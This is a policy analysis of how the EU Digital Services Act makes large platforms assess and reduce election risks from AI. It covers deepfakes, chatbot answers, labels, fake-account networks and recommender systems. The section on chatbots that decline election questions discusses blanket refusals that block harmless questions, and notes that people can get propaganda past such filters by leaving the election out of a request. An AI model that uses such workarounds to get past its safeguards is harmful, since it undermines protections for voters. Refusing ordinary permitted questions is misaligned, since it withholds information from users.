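Companies differ in which AI risks they assess. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessment added risks from people's unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere.

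The Commission's announcement of the Grok investigation lists illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being, but not elections. Grok's "Explain this post" button, which gave slanted explanations of posts about abortion in tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues, is as much a part of X as the image editor. A decision against X over the images would therefore help to establish that X must assess the button too, but it would not show how large the risk to elections is.

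### Tools and channels outside the duties

The table shows who has to assess the election risk of each tool or channel under the DSA, as of December 2026.

| Tool or channel | Who must assess it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT answers that use web search | OpenAI, from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT answers without search | OpenAI, if chat is a related system |
| Grok inside X | X, if Grok is part of the service or a related system |
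| Grok's own website and app | Nobody, unless the Commission designates them |
| Stand-alone image, voice and video generators | Nobody, unless the Commission designates them |
| Models that people download and run themselves | Nobody |
| Platforms with fewer than 45 million EU users | Nobody |
| Private messages and phone calls | Nobody |

A stand-alone generator does not normally share its users' content with the public, so it is not a platform, even if it has many customers. A generator with a large public gallery might qualify as one, by the same reasoning Lorente and Gardhouse apply to custom GPTs.

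A very large platform still has to assess the spread of fakes that appear on it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to assess scam advertisements, including those with AI-made impersonations of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If that finding stands, a platform cannot excuse itself because someone else's software made the fake.

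Downloadable models are even further outside the DSA's reach, because no company runs a service that the Commission could designate. Anyone can run one on rented computers, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues even a small model could be made persuasive. The AI Act may place duties on the model's developer, but the DSA does not require a person who uses the model in a campaign to assess its risks.

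The user threshold also suits national elections poorly. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have more than 45 million inhabitants. In the other 23 member states, a platform could reach every resident and still be exempt from the risk duties if it had few users abroad. The Commission concluded in November 2025 that the threshold was well calibrated, because it captures services with a large reach across the EU. The Commission must evaluate the whole law by November 2027, and it has acknowledged that it may have to revisit its view of the categories because of generative AI.

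Private messages and phone calls fall outside both categories. A fake shared in family chat groups may reach as many people as one on a public feed, but no company has to estimate its reach.

For fabricated clips, the gap in coverage is mainly where they are made and in private channels. The gap is smaller for coordinated accounts, because they need an audience and the largest audiences are on designated platforms. Coverage of the tools behind these accounts is less clear. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent its seven reporters, and OpenAI's duty to assess that kind of use may depend on whether writing without search counts as a related system.

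Wrong answers and persuasion in conversation are the risks covered least. The law firm Burges Salmon suggests that other chatbots with live web search could join ChatGPT on the list, but they would qualify only if their search functions reach 45 million EU users. A chatbot can also persuade people without a search function. Under the narrowest reading of the law, OpenAI could assess every search answer about the French election but leave out a nine-minute conversation in which ChatGPT argues for one of the candidates.

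## How platforms assess election and AI risks

Once a tool counts as part of a very large service, the company that runs the service must assess the risk the tool poses to elections. If the company understates that risk in its yearly assessment, it also has to do less about it, because Article 35 only requires measures against the risks the company has identified.

### What an assessment must cover

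The four groups of risk in Article 34 overlap. A faked sexual video of a woman running for mayor could fall into all of them because it may be illegal, invades her privacy, could drive her out of the race, and is a form of gender-based violence, which the Act puts in the same group as harm to health. Companies divide up the groups differently. X carried out 13 separate assessments in 2025 and examined the right to private life together with gender-based violence. Meta's 2024 assessment of Facebook was far more detailed. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* reports that Meta took seven categories from the Act, added one for deceptive content, and ended up with 19 problem areas and 122 individual risks.

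A company must consider how its recommender system, moderation, advertising, enforcement of its terms, use of data and manipulation by fake accounts influence each risk. It must also take regional and linguistic differences into account. In the case of the fake clip on Plaza, the invented video app, the company would have to ask why likes from several hundred linked accounts raised the clip's ranking, and whether any moderator on duty that weekend spoke the candidate's language.

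### How companies calculate a score

The Act asks companies to weigh how severe each possible harm would be and how probable it is. Most large social networks do this in the same order. They first estimate the inherent risk, which is the risk if the company took no precautions. Then they rate the strength of their precautions, or controls, and arrive at the residual risk that remains. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

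inherent risk = severity × probability

residual risk = inherent risk × control score

Stronger controls get a lower control score, so they shrink the result.

Platforms assess risk so differently that comparing their results is nearly impossible. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the 2024 reports for the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. X divides severity into scope (how grave the harm is), scale (how many people it reaches) and remediability (whether anyone can undo it). Google uses only scope and remediability, and Meta also considers which groups the harm affects. LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X grade severity on five levels, Pinterest on four and Snapchat on three, while Google doesn't grade it by level. Tier 1 is the most urgent level at X and TikTok, but at Meta higher tier numbers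 mean higher risk.

The last step can also remove large differences between risks. Before accounting for its controls, Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property breaches at tier 2. After accounting for them, it rated all three at tier 2. The final rating depends heavily on the company's confidence in its own precautions, which outsiders find hardest to check.

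For July 2024 to June 2025, for example, X rated the probability of election-related harm as "possible", partly because election-related cases made up a small share of its actions on user reports. It also judged that the period's 11 national elections carried much less risk than the previous year's European Parliament election. It rated severity as high because politics is among the most popular topics on the service, but considered the harm "possibly remediable" because it can attach a label or a Community Note, a correction written by users, to a post. These ratings made the inherent risk medium. X rated its controls as "defined" and the residual risk as medium, and placed election risk in Tier 2.

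Outsiders can follow these steps more easily than those in most reports, but they cannot check them. X blacked out most of the figures behind the ratings, and the verbal ratings alone do not determine the result. X gave public health the same verbal ratings ("possible", high severity, medium inherent risk and "defined" controls), yet it rated the residual risk low and put the subject in Tier 3. More exact numbers behind the verbal ratings may explain the difference, or X may have used its judgement.

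### A fake recording 48 hours before a vote

Suppose another fake recording appears on Plaza two days before an election in a country with 5 million voters. Two million of them hear it before the polls close, and Plaza labels it after five days. Plaza scores the risk twice, once over the whole year and once over the last 48 hours of the campaign.

All the numbers in the table are invented, and the method loosely follows X's. Severity is the average of three ratings from 1 to 5, and probability runs from 1 to 4. The control score runs from 0 (perfect controls) to 1 (useless controls). Plaza rates results below 5 as low, from 5 to 10 as medium, and above 10 as high.

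| Step | Whole year | Last 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4 | 4 |
| Scale | 1 (2 million of 50 million users) | 5 (2 million of 5 million voters) |
| Remediability (5 = impossible to undo) | 2 (a label can correct the fake) | 5 (the label comes after the vote) |
| Severity | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Probability | 2 (election fakes are 0.1% of the posts Plaza acts on) | 3 (they are 8%) |
| Inherent risk | 4.7 | 14 |
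| Control score | 0.5 (Plaza labels most fakes eventually) | 1 (no label arrives in time) |
| Residual risk | 2.3, low | 14, high |

Both columns describe the same recording, but the residual risk is six times as high in the second. Severity and controls each account for a factor of 2, and probability for a factor of 1.5.

Plaza's probability rating for election fakes is lower for the whole year than for a two-day period within it because Plaza measures the share of its moderation work that concerns these fakes, which is almost none on most days. A true yearly probability would be the higher of the two, since a fake is more likely to appear at some point in a year than in any particular two days of it. X used a similar proxy when it pointed to the small share of its actions that concerned elections.

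The yearly score also gives Plaza little reason to label fakes faster. If Plaza could label such a fake within an hour, the control score for the last 48 hours might fall to 0.5 and the residual risk to 7, which is medium. But the yearly score would stay at 2.3, because it counts labels regardless of when they arrive.

X partly avoids this problem. It assesses each national election separately to decide which extra measures to use, and reviews its enforcement afterwards. But the rating it published covers all of that year's elections together, so the public cannot see whether X considered any one of them dangerous.

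### What the companies reported

The first public assessments appeared in November 2024. Two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, reviewed the assessments of the six services that matter most for elections. Their review, *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025), found that companies mostly looked for people misusing their services and seldom asked whether the services themselves caused harm.

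Google's general finding concerned "highly motivated bad actors" and covered elections but not civic discourse, which the Act also names. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although Instagram has younger users and relies more on influencers. X argued that its causal influence on elections was hard to prove. That is true, but the Act only requires the harm to be foreseeable.

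TikTok put election misinformation in Tier 1, its highest priority, but described the impact as moderate. Reviewers disagree about how it treated coordinated accounts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that TikTok's eight pages on elections leave coordinated inauthentic behaviour out of the definition of the risk. Reich and Calabrese credit TikTok with considering such behaviour and listing measures against it. Both could be right if TikTok defined the risk narrowly but listed measures that went beyond its definition. Coordinated accounts later became a main concern of the Commission's case on TikTok and the Romanian election.

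Reich and Calabrese also complained that companies had made no effort to show how they followed the Commission's election guidelines. This criticism is fair for Meta's 2024 reports, but the Google, TikTok and X reports they reviewed dated from 2023, before the Commission published the guidelines in March 2024.

The second round came out in late 2025, and the two groups graded it in *From First to Second Iteration* (2026). They asked whether each company examined its own design as a source of risk, how broadly it understood civic discourse, whether outsiders could verify that its measures worked, and how openly it described its staff and consultations. Grades ranged from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle. Meta got "very weak" for verifiability and "weak" on the other three questions. Google and LinkedIn each got "limited" on two questions, and none of the three companies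 scored higher on any question.

LinkedIn came closest to examining its own design. It explained how its feed works and considered whether the design could worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional character kept the risk low. TikTok also described its recommender system more clearly than before and acknowledged that content can spread very fast. The overall verdict was still that the companies had not made substantial progress in a year. None published baseline figures, or rates at which their systems amplify political content, that would let a reader judge whether a measure had worked.

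These grades are the judgement of two groups that had already published their own, broader list of risks to civic discourse, including polarisation, incivility and echo chambers. Regulators do not fully share that view. In their 2026 report on systemic risks, they warn that the category does not cover all unpleasant debate and that democracy requires people to tolerate opposing opinions. A company that leaves incivility out of its assessment may therefore be reading the law correctly. The complaint about missing figures is stronger, because it applies however broadly one defines the risk.

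The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* also found that the first round of reports, covering all 19 services, gave no new information about platform risks or about whether measures worked. Companies already have some of the missing evidence from experiments on their products, and the institute wants the reports to include the combined results. For elections, companies could publish how much a warning label slowed the spread of a fake. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) covers the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and doubts that they can provide meaningful transparency in their current form.

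Generative AI became much more prominent over the same years. In its 2025 election chapter, X states that it enforces its rules regardless of how content was made. That is a sensible principle for moderators, but it does not help X rate the risk, because generative AI can change how often fakes appear and how convincing they are. X's reports also leave out its own chatbot, Grok.

Scott and Jahangir found that most companies still described AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but by 2026 discussed it in their assessments of every kind of harm. TikTok wrote that AI had made illegal content easier to create, and the marketplace AliExpress wrote that fake reviews had become harder to tell from real ones. Scott and Jahangir also traced four topics through the 2026 reports of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. They chose the topics themselves,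 and their search tool can miss passages that use different words, so the omission of elections is weak evidence about what the companies wrote. It does suggest that attention has shifted away from elections since 2024.

### The regulators' own summary

The Act requires the European Board for Digital Services, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best practices for reducing them. The second report, dated 1 July 2026, drew on the public documents of 25 services and on submissions from researchers and civil society groups (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

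Its election chapter covers false information about voting, the harassment of candidates and voters, and foreign interference, citing both companies and outside groups for each. The chapter's warnings about AI come only from civil society groups. Some reported that chatbots spread false information, and others that realistic fakes were being used to impersonate public figures. Democracy Reporting International told the Board that chatbots gave false information in answer to basic questions from ordinary users, not only when someone tried to provoke errors.

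On gender-based violence and public security, by contrast, the Board says both companies and outsiders raised the role of generative AI. The difference may partly reflect how the Board sorted its examples, which it calls illustrative. Its public security chapter quotes Instagram's 2025 assessment, in which Meta names EU elections and advances in generative AI together as trends that could affect the risk. But a company that mentions AI as a trend has done less to assess the risks of AI than a group that questions chatbots and records their errors.

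Watolla reviewed the first edition of the Board's report, from November 2025, and found that it was a summary, although the Act calls for an assessment. The Board often did not say which companies or groups had reported a risk, and did not show how risks varied between countries. It listed measures without judging whether they worked. Watolla also criticised the Board for covering only risks that had already materialised, but this seems to be a misreading, because in the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board says it does not give an overview of such cases.

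The second edition sorts the measures by type of service, which makes them easier to use. But the Board again declines to call any practice good and states that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply. Companies therefore cannot learn from the report whether "possible" was an acceptable rating for the probability of election harm.

### Should the duties stay open?

When the first assessments were due in August 2023, AlgorithmWatch (2023) complained that the law was "remarkably quiet" about how companies should carry them out and what lawmakers expected. The Act gives examples of systemic risks but sets no unit for measuring them and no threshold for when a risk becomes unacceptable.

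Amazon raised a related question when it challenged its designation in the EU's General Court, arguing that a shop does not pose the kind of risk the Act was meant for. The court rejected this argument in *Amazon v Commission* in November 2025. It held that lawmakers were entitled to conclude that services with more than 45 million users, including marketplaces, may pose systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal content or infringing fundamental rights such as consumer protection. On this reading, a service's reach is enough to make it subject to the duties, whatever its purpose. LinkedIn could not avoid these duties by citing its professional character, though it can still use that character to justify a low risk score. The court did not decide how companies should calculate these scores, because the case was about designation.

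Defenders of the open wording see it as a way to learn. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes the framework as a collaborative process in which companies assess themselves and outsiders contribute what they know. A detailed checklist from 2022 would almost certainly have left out chatbots. The open duty let the Commission investigate Grok without waiting for a new law. Reich and Calabrese partly agree, writing that the lack of a template may have brought up issues that a rigid one would have missed, but that the Commission has now seen enough reports to set a common structure.

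If the argument is right, the reports should improve from year to year. On elections, the two advocacy groups saw little improvement between the first and second rounds. On child protection, by contrast, the Commission issued detailed guidelines in July 2025, and a year later most companies compared their practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. This suggests that companies learn faster when a regulator has told them what to measure, though the comparison is imperfect because a separate article of the Act also protects minors and regulators have made the subject their first priority.

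*Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes benchmarks for judging how platforms manage risks to electoral processes. The Commission could adopt similar benchmarks in the revised election guidelines it is preparing.

Learning also requires companies to be frank about their weaknesses, but they have reasons not to be. X writes in its 2025 assessment that nobody should use the results for other regulatory or litigation purposes. In its decision against X, the European Commission (2026) responded to the claim that relying on risk reports as evidence creates "adverse incentives". X's concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to a weak control gives investigators a place to start. But if the Commission could not use the reports, companies could describe a danger and do nothing about it. Political pressure may make companies even more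 guarded. Bernard (2025) notes in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that the second round of reports appeared amid growing tension between EU regulators and American platforms.

### New models between assessments

X's third assessment describes its service as it stood around 30 June 2025. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July and replaced it with Grok 4.1 in November. A company can therefore release a model and replace it between two yearly assessments, after users have asked it questions during several national campaigns.

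The duty to assess features with a "critical impact" before launch could cover such changes, but the Act does not define "critical", and regulators have not used the word consistently. One passage of the Board's 2026 report describes the duty as applying to features likely to have "an impact", and the European Commission has summarised it the same way. Under this looser wording, almost any chatbot update would need its own assessment, whereas under the stricter wording a company can argue that replacing the model behind an existing feature with a better one does not create a new feature.

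The Grok investigation may settle part of this. The Commission, as quoted by IT-Online, describes Grok's functions in X as having a critical impact on X's risk profile. If the final decision confirms this, companies will know that adding a chatbot to a social network can have a critical impact, but not whether replacing the chatbot's model can.

Pre-launch assessments also reach the public late. The Board says that companies must publish them as part of the yearly cycle. Companies can publish sooner, and Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) came out earlier than the Act required.

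Because election dates are much easier to predict than model releases, a company could repeat its assessment a few weeks before each national vote, using the models and ranking software that voters will encounter, and score the final days separately. X's internal election assessments are already a step in this direction. With 11 national elections a year, this would mean about one short assessment a month.

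## What platforms do to reduce the risks

Once a company has rated its election risk, Article 35 requires it to tailor its measures to the specific risks it found and pay particular attention to fundamental rights. The measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but the Act does not define that standard. One recital ties proportionality to the company's economic capacity and to the need to avoid unnecessary restrictions on its service. "Effective" is the hardest of the three terms to apply because companies have published few measurements.

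The article introduces its examples with "may include, where applicable", so none of them is compulsory in every case. In the example most relevant to election fakes, the company marks deepfakes prominently and gives users an easy way to mark them too. This example covers only items that could pass as authentic, so an obvious cartoon of a prime minister needs no mark.

### The election guidelines of 2024

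Article 35 also lets the European Commission publish guidelines on particular risks. Its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) cover elections. They are not binding, but the Commission expects a company that chooses other measures to show that those measures work equally well.

Much of the advice concerns preparation. The Commission recommends that companies have election measures running at least one to six months before an electoral period and for at least a month afterwards, with a dedicated team that knows the country and its language. Companies should also rehearse a procedure for sudden incidents, involve senior managers in it, and consider staffing offices around the world so that someone is always on duty. The guidelines set no deadline in hours for dealing with a fake.

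After the vote, the company should review how it did, including the average and spread of its response times and how many people saw the content it acted on. The Commission wants companies to publish a version of the review. If Plaza did so, the public could learn about the five-day wait for a label long before the audit came out.

The passages on generative AI separate services that can create deceptive content from services that can spread it. A company whose service creates content should make the output detectable, for instance with watermarks. It should test the system on election questions before release, base answers on official sources where it can, warn users about errors, and track how accurate the answers are. A company whose service spreads content should label deepfakes clearly, keep the label attached when users share the item, and limit how far its recommender system spreads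 deceptive AI content. Both kinds of company should leave room for parody and satire.

AlgorithmWatch argued during the consultation that the guidelines should not prescribe techniques such as watermarking, because the best methods depend on the election and change quickly. It wanted companies to find and share the best current research before each vote. The final text partly reflects this view, listing watermarks as one option among several. This flexibility makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but it makes it hard to show that a company broke the rules by not using a particular technique.

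### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation, signed by technology companies, fact-checkers, advertisers and civil society groups, contains more detailed promises. It began in 2018 as self-regulation, according to *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), a review by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers. In February 2025, the Commission and the Board recognised it as a code of conduct under the DSA. Since 1 July 2025, the yearly independent audit of a very large service has had to cover the promises the service made under the code.

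The Code is still voluntary. X left in 2023, and signatories choose which measures they accept. For example, TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) states that the company did not sign up to a measure on giving outside auditors access to check its figures on monetisation and disinformation. The audit therefore checks a company against commitments it chose, so it is easier to pass for a company that committed to less. A recital in the DSA offers a partial remedy, because the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when it decides whether a company broke the DSA.

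The Code also set up a rapid response system for elections. Fact-checkers and civil society groups can alert a platform to urgent cases, and the platform reviews them under its own rules. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, quotes TikTok describing the system as a way to "streamline the exchange of information" between these groups and the platforms. The system is probably the quickest official way to report a clip like the one on Plaza, although an alert does not oblige the platform to remove anything. There is little public evidence of the system's results. In the section of its Code report on covert operations across several platforms, TikTok entered "N/A" for the number of actions it took because of shared information.

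In election stress tests, the Commission and national regulators present companies with invented incidents and discuss how they would respond. TikTok took part in one before the German federal election of February 2025 (TikTok, 2025), and its later Code report also mentions a session in Romania. A test can reveal that a company has no contact person for a country or no plan for election weekend, but not how many fakes the company would miss, because the organisers hand the incident to its staff.

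### How an AI label gets onto a video

Platforms can label an AI-generated video based on disclosure by the person who posts it, a mark in the file, or software that estimates whether AI was used. TikTok requires users to disclose realistic AI content and gives them a switch for doing so, but someone trying to deceive voters will not use it.

Marks in the file are called provenance data. The most widely backed standard is Content Credentials, which belongs to an industry coalition called C2PA. When a participating generator makes a video, it attaches a signed record of how the video was made. The platform can read the record at upload and label the video automatically.

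Labelling AI content from data about its origin only works if every company that handles the content does its part. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from a standards body for the news industry, describes images from Meta's AI tool that Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had recorded their origin in a different data field, which the other platforms apparently did not check. In a Washington Post test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on an uploaded video. Only YouTube gave any notice, in the video's description.

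An attacker can easily avoid labels that rely on data attached to a file. This data often disappears when someone copies or re-records the file, and a person who runs a downloaded model does not have to add it. Watermarks hidden in the picture or sound survive ordinary copying better, but a platform can read them only if it has the right detector.

Detection software examines the content itself, so it can catch fakes that carry no mark. It also makes mistakes, and the detector in the Canadian election study missed about a fifth of the AI images in its test. Some AI companies offer tools for detecting content made by their own systems. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported finding such tools for six of thirteen companies and fooling all but one of the tools.

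Even a correct label can be easy to miss. According to Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), TikTok put its label on the video, while Meta's was in a menu and YouTube's in the description. X and LinkedIn had no clear rule requiring users to disclose AI content. It is hard to call a label inside a menu a "prominent marking". YouTube has since started to label AI videos automatically, but The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) notes that the label does not affect how often YouTube recommends the video or whether it earns money.

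### The AI Act's duty on generators

The DSA's marking example concerns platforms that display fakes, and it leaves out AI-written text. Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires companies that build generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial.

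The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment adopted that summer gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Most well-known tools therefore came under the marking duty only this month, and all the tests of label coverage described here were done before then.

In *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation*, Förster, Deck and colleagues (2025) saw the lack of industry and enforcement standards as the continuing problem. A code of practice under the AI Act now fills part of that gap. It gives guidance on watermarks, metadata and visible disclosure, with different obligations for companies that provide generators and those that use them (Tech Policy Press, *What the EU's new AI Code of Practice means for labeling deepfakes*). Signatories also commit to offering a tool that checks whether content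 is AI-made, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The two laws still leave gaps. The AI Act requires generators to mark their output, but it does not require social networks to look for the mark. That step depends on Article 35 of the DSA, which lists marking only as an optional example. Somebody who wants to deceive voters can also choose a generator whose developer ignores the law.

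### Why 75.7 million labels do not show how many fakes TikTok catches

TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically, according to Scott and Jahangir. They say it was unclear whether these were all the synthetic content on the platform.

Without that total, the number is not enough to judge how well the system works. TikTok labelled about 95% of AI videos if users uploaded 80 million that year, but only a quarter if they uploaded 300 million. A rising count could mean better detection or simply more AI videos. In September 2025, TikTok had reported 8.7 million videos labelled by their creators and about 5.5 million, or roughly 39%, labelled automatically. The later figures suggest that the software now applies a larger share of the labels, assuming that TikTok counted the same way both times.

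The count also mixes easy cases with hard ones. TikTok automatically labels videos made with its own AI effects, which requires no detection. A harmless AI video of a cat counts as much as a deepfake of a candidate. The total doesn't show whether a label appeared before or after most people had watched the video.

Outsiders can estimate label coverage by uploading material they know to be AI-made. In the autumn of 2025, Indicator published 516 such posts on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. An Indicator reporter repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved. These rates probably overstate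 how often platforms label election fakes, because the reporter used mainstream tools and did not try to avoid the labels.

Another way is to search for AI content already circulating. The research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results and on 23% of it on Instagram, where it found only 13 such posts. Science Feedback's fact-checkers examined widely viewed posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation. They had to recognise the AI content by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing unlabelled fakes, and the true share may be lower.

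Science Feedback gives an overall rate of 16.5%, with 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and nothing for the rest. The platform figures are probably each platform's contribution to the total, because an overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. Judging by the other numbers in the report, TikTok's own rate would then be a little under a quarter.

### What labels do to belief

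Labels make people more sceptical of fake images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images, some labelled and some not. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by only 0.14, while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was made with AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. Telling people only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether they said they would share it.

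Platforms mostly use the weaker wording, labelling pictures as AI-made rather than misleading. They have a good reason, because a company can often establish that AI made a picture without anyone checking whether its message is false. A "misleading" label needs a fact-checker, and a platform may not have time for that two days before a vote.

Labels seem to do even less against written arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with political messages on several policies. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw an authorship label believed it, but the messages persuaded them about as much as unlabeled ones. This is plausible, because readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while a photograph is evidence only if the event it shows happened. Marking AI-written comments, as the AI Act requires generators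 to do, may therefore help platforms find networks of fake accounts more than it helps readers resist their arguments.

Incomplete labelling can also backfire. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Germans twelve Instagram-style posts, half of them made or altered with AI. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. But people who saw labels on some posts also found the unlabelled images slightly more authentic, an increase about a fifth the size of that drop. This effect is useful for real images, but it can also make fakes that the platform missed more convincing.

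A rough calculation shows how much coverage matters. Let *c* be the share of fakes that the platform labels, and suppose that every unlabelled fake gains as much credibility as the unlabelled images did in the experiment:

average change in perceived authenticity of fakes = −0.27 × *c* + 0.054 × (1 − *c*)

| Share of fakes labelled | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One in six | 0 |
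| One in three | −0.05 |
| Two in three | −0.16 |
| All | −0.27 |

The gains and losses cancel out when one fake in six is labelled, which is almost exactly the 16.5% figure. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, because people who see few labels may infer less from a missing one. But labelling a third of fakes, as TikTok did in Indicator's second test, could still have a much smaller benefit than in experiments where every fake was labelled.

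Knowing that a video is fake does not always undo the harm. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports on an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a real speech or a fake one in which a politician said something extreme. Most doubted the fake, yet they thought less of the politician. A fact-check right afterwards further lowered belief in the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage faded within a week, but that helps little if the vote is three days away. The researchers used voice actors and outlandish statements, so a subtler fake might do more harm. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three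 smaller experiments in which a faked confession to a crime or moral transgression still influenced people who had been warned beforehand.

### Removing networks of accounts

Platforms identify coordinated accounts by their behaviour. TikTok bans networks of accounts run by a single operator, bought followers, and invented personas meant to mislead. Its investigators look for accounts that share devices or spread the same message together, hide their location or identity, and try to sway a public debate. They don't need to prove that any post is false. Real people who openly campaign together for a cause don't break the rules.

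Evading bans on networks of linked accounts is harder for an attacker than removing a label from AI content. The attacker needs new accounts, must hide the links between them, and loses the followers of every banned account. AI agents that behave less alike would make evasion easier. TikTok says that banned networks try to return, and it removes accounts linked to earlier ones.

TikTok reports that fake accounts equalled 2.46% of its monthly EU users in the second half of 2025, but this figure, like the label count, includes only what the platform has identified. Outside reports give some idea of what it misses. Democracy Reporting International, for example, found hundreds of accounts impersonating parties and candidates, most of which TikTok then removed. Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election was a much harder test of the same methods.

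### Changing what the recommender system spreads

A platform can also leave a post up but stop recommending it. This restricts speech less than removal does, and an attacker may not notice it. TikTok keeps some content out of its main feed, including videos that trick people into liking or following. It also sends a video for further review once its views pass a certain level. Such a check could have caught the Plaza clip before two million people heard it, if the threshold was low enough and a reviewer was on duty. An attacker could respond by posting many slightly different copies that each stay below the threshold.

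Nobody outside the companies has measured how much these changes reduce the reach of election fakes. Science Feedback measured a related quantity, engagement per post relative to follower count. On X, accounts that repeatedly post misinformation got about ten times as much engagement by this measure as credible accounts of similar size, up from about four times in early 2025. On YouTube, the ratio rose from about 8.5 to 11. The researchers read this as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading posts, but it could also mean that people react more to outrageous claims, whatever the ranking. Only an experiment that changes the ranking for some users can distinguish between these explanations. The Commission's guidelines recommend such tests, and large platforms run them routinely.

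### Limits on political advertising

TikTok bans paid political advertising, including political videos that creators are paid to make. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025, when new EU transparency rules for such advertisements took effect. A ban removes the easiest way to buy an audience for a fake, but only if the company catches disguised political advertisements. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed 2,044 advertisements in the EU under its misinformation rules, after users had seen them about 1.1 million times. It counts political advertisements separately.

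The obvious way around a ban on political advertising is to pay influencers privately. The platform then sees an ordinary video and has no record of the payment. The public also loses information, because platforms must keep a searchable archive of the advertisements they show and who paid for them, and private payments to influencers do not appear in it.

### Chatbots that decline election questions

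On 14 March 2024, the Commission sent formal requests for information about generative AI to eight services: Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they assessed and reduced risks such as false answers from chatbots, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April for the rest.

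After Microsoft gave an incomplete reply about Bing, the Commission demanded internal documents and data on 17 May about two of Bing's AI features, the chatbot Copilot and an image generator. It gave Microsoft until 27 May and warned that it could fine the company up to 1% of its yearly turnover for incomplete answers. The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case against Bing over this, and the companies' answers are not public. The requests show that the Commission can get information within weeks, but outsiders cannot tell whether the answers satisfied it.

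In 2024, more chatbots began refusing to answer questions about elections. A simple filter checks whether a question concerns an election and, if so, replaces the model's answer with a standard reply, such as a referral to an official website. It is impossible to tell how much of this change was due to the Commission, because journalists and researchers were publicizing chatbots' embarrassing errors in the same months.

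Filters that stop a chatbot from answering election questions are an easy way to prevent wrong answers about how to vote, where there is usually no attacker trying to get round them. They work less well against people who want the chatbot to write propaganda, who can leave the election out of their request. Filters can also miss questions in smaller languages, or block harmless ones about how parliament works. AlgorithmWatch proposed a compromise in which a chatbot answers every election question with a ranked list of links, like a traditional search engine. Voters could still find the information, but they would have to read the sources themselves.

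The refusals did not last, and the Commission's guidelines do not require them. Companies could instead publish results by country and language from the accuracy checks that the guidelines recommend. A voter in Slovakia would then know whether the chatbot gives accurate information about Slovak postal voting.

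## How independent auditors reach their opinions and what they found

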